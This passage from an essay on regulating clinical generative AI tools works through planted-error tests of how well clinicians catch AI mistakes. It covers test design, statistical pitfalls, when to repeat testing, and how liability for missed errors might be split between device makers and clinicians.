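The threshold follows from the tool's error rate $p$ and the largest residual error $r$ that the regulator will accept:

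$$c\,d\,a\ \ge\ 1-\frac{r}{p}.$$

For a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, some invented limits give these thresholds:

| Harm if an error gets through | Acceptable residual error | Share of errors users must stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 1.5% | 25% |
| Serious | 0.5% | 75% |
| Life-threatening | 0.1% | 95% |

A maker can also meet the limit by improving the tool's accuracy. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the tool would meet the limit for serious harm even if nobody checked its output.

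Suppose a maker needs to show that users stop 75% of errors. It recruits 80 clinicians, who each review 50 outputs, five of them wrong. That makes 400 planted errors among 4,000 outputs, and takes 333 hours at five minutes an output. The clinicians check 360 of the 400 wrong outputs and recognise 320 as wrong, so $c$ is 90% and $d$ is about 89%. If every correction comes in time, they stop 80% of the errors. The usual 95% confidence interval is

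$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{400}},$$

or 76.1% to 83.9%. The whole interval is above 75%, so the product seems to pass.

But one clinician's results on five errors are likely to be correlated, because a careless person tends to miss several. If the correlation is 0.2, the 400 errors provide only as much information as $400/(1+4\times0.2)$, or about 222, independent ones. The interval widens to between 74.7% and 85.3%, and the product narrowly fails. With nine more clinicians who had the same average results, it would have passed. The regulator should therefore fix the sample size in advance, or a maker could keep recruiting clinicians until its product passed.

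The test should also count the correct outputs that clinicians reject. Suppose they review 1,000 real outputs, 20 of them wrong. If they catch 16 of the errors but reject 5% of the correct outputs, they lose 49 correct answers. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. A second look at a drug alert takes little time, but rejecting a correct warning of a stroke could be fatal.

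An overall detection rate can hide a kind of error that users usually miss. Suppose 300 of the planted errors are misquoted figures, of which clinicians catch 285, and 100 are missing facts, of which they catch 35. They still catch 320 of the 400 errors, or 80%, but only 35% of the missing facts. The regulator should set a separate threshold for each kind of error that could do serious harm.

The biggest problem is that people check more carefully when they know they are being tested. This test also keeps them alert because 10% of its outputs are wrong, compared with 2% in normal use. Matching the real rate would take 20,000 outputs to get the same 400 errors. Payment and immediate feedback can also raise the result, as they did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. A hospital could get more realistic results by planting errors in routine work, with staff's general consent, and withdrawing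 each one before anyone acted on it. However, an error withdrawn too late could injure a patient.

The planted errors may also not resemble the ones users will meet. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's warning that, for generative AI, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing of a representative sample. A test of common questions could miss how users respond to unusual ones. Some errors are also hard to plant. Experts can change a dose in the oncologist's review and agree that it is wrong, but they may not agree on whether the review gives one trial too much weight.

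The maker shouldn't choose the errors, since it would be tempted to choose obvious ones. An outside body could keep a secret, changing set of errors, though someone would have to pay for it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked the agency for risk-based standards for how vendors and developers measure devices after release, and for help with incentives and infrastructure. The second request matters because hospitals would have to provide many of the clinicians for such tests.

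### When to repeat the test

A test result applies to one version of a product in one kind of use. When the IMDRF addressed medical software again in January 2025, it added a reminder to revisit the description of risk as software changes, according to RAPS (2025). A substantial model update should therefore trigger a new test, even if it improves the model, because users may check a better tool less often.

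Longer outputs should trigger one too. Suppose a clinician has 40 minutes to check a report, and each claim takes two minutes. She can check every claim in a 20-claim report, and if she recognises 90% of the errors she examines, she catches 90% of the errors. If the next version writes 200 claims, she can check only a tenth of them in the same time. If she picks them at random, she will catch about 9% of the errors, even if the model is no less accurate and every claim still has a link.

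A trade group for device makers told the FDA that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale, MedTech Dive reported. This is reasonable for the model's own errors if its patients stay much the same. But a locked model can still become less safe as its users get used to it. If clinicians check 90% of outputs in the first month and 50% a year later, the share of errors they stop could fall from 80% to about 44%. A small test repeated each year would detect a fall that large.

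### Who pays for a missed error?

Suppose a tool that passed its test recommends ten times the right dose, a clinician approves the dose, and the patient is badly hurt. The maker will point out that most clinicians in the trial caught such errors, and the clinician will reply that the maker's software produced this one.

Provider groups told the FDA in October 2026 that developers should be accountable for generative AI devices, Vaidya reported. The American Medical Association also wants to limit physicians' liability for using AI and keep it in line with existing medical law. The best argument for holding developers accountable is that they control the error rate. Suppose a tool gives 100,000 outputs a year, 2% of them wrong, and its users stop 80% of the errors. If one in 100 of the remaining 400 errors causes an injury costing $500,000, that is four injuries and $2 million a year. If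 clinicians' insurers pay for everything, the maker saves nothing by halving its error rate, although doing so would prevent two injuries a year.

The same figures support holding professionals responsible. If clinicians paid nothing and became so careless that they stopped only 20% of errors, 1,600 errors would get through and cause 16 injuries. Halving the tool's error rate would still leave eight injuries, twice as many as at the start. A clinician also knows things about her patient that the developer doesn't, and she can refuse to act.

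Physicians' organisations do want that authority. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, saying that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". It would be hard for physicians to insist on this and also deny any responsibility when their judgement fails. But the AMA asks for limited liability, not immunity, and professionals can reasonably accept blame for carelessness without accepting it for every error they fail to catch.

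The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing emergency. A clinician who has six seconds to approve each order is in a similar position, because her signature makes her look responsible even though she can't do the checking it implies.

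The argument doesn't excuse everyone who signs. A clinician who has ten minutes, opens the right page and ignores a clear contradiction has real control. Planted-error tests could help courts distinguish clinicians like this from those who had little chance of catching the error. If 90% of comparable clinicians catch that kind of error in their normal time, missing it suggests carelessness. If only 20% do, a clinician who misses it has done what most of her colleagues would have done. Test results wouldn't settle a case, since most of a profession can be careless, but they are better evidence than a line in the instructions telling users to verify every output.

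Makers might use the test results twice, first to get lighter regulation and then to blame anyone who missed an error. A maker that tells a regulator its users stop 80% of errors is also admitting that they will miss 20%. It would be fair to make the maker compensate patients for those misses as a cost of selling the product, and to let it recover money from others, possibly including hospitals, only if the conditions for checking fell well below those in the test. If the maker tested its tool with five minutes for each output and a hospital allows 30 seconds, the hospital has removed most of the protection, and the clinician may have had no say in it.

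Many products also depend on a general model from another company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that, under one of the FDA's 2026 ideas, a model's developer could give the agency a file about it, but device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective. An injured patient would therefore naturally claim against the device maker first, leaving it to recover from the model's developer through their contract. Digital Health Insights describes another FDA idea, testing the clinician and the device together as a team, and says it is unclear how this would fit with liability. Even if the team passed with a single score, a court would still have to divide damages for an injury between the clinician and the device maker.
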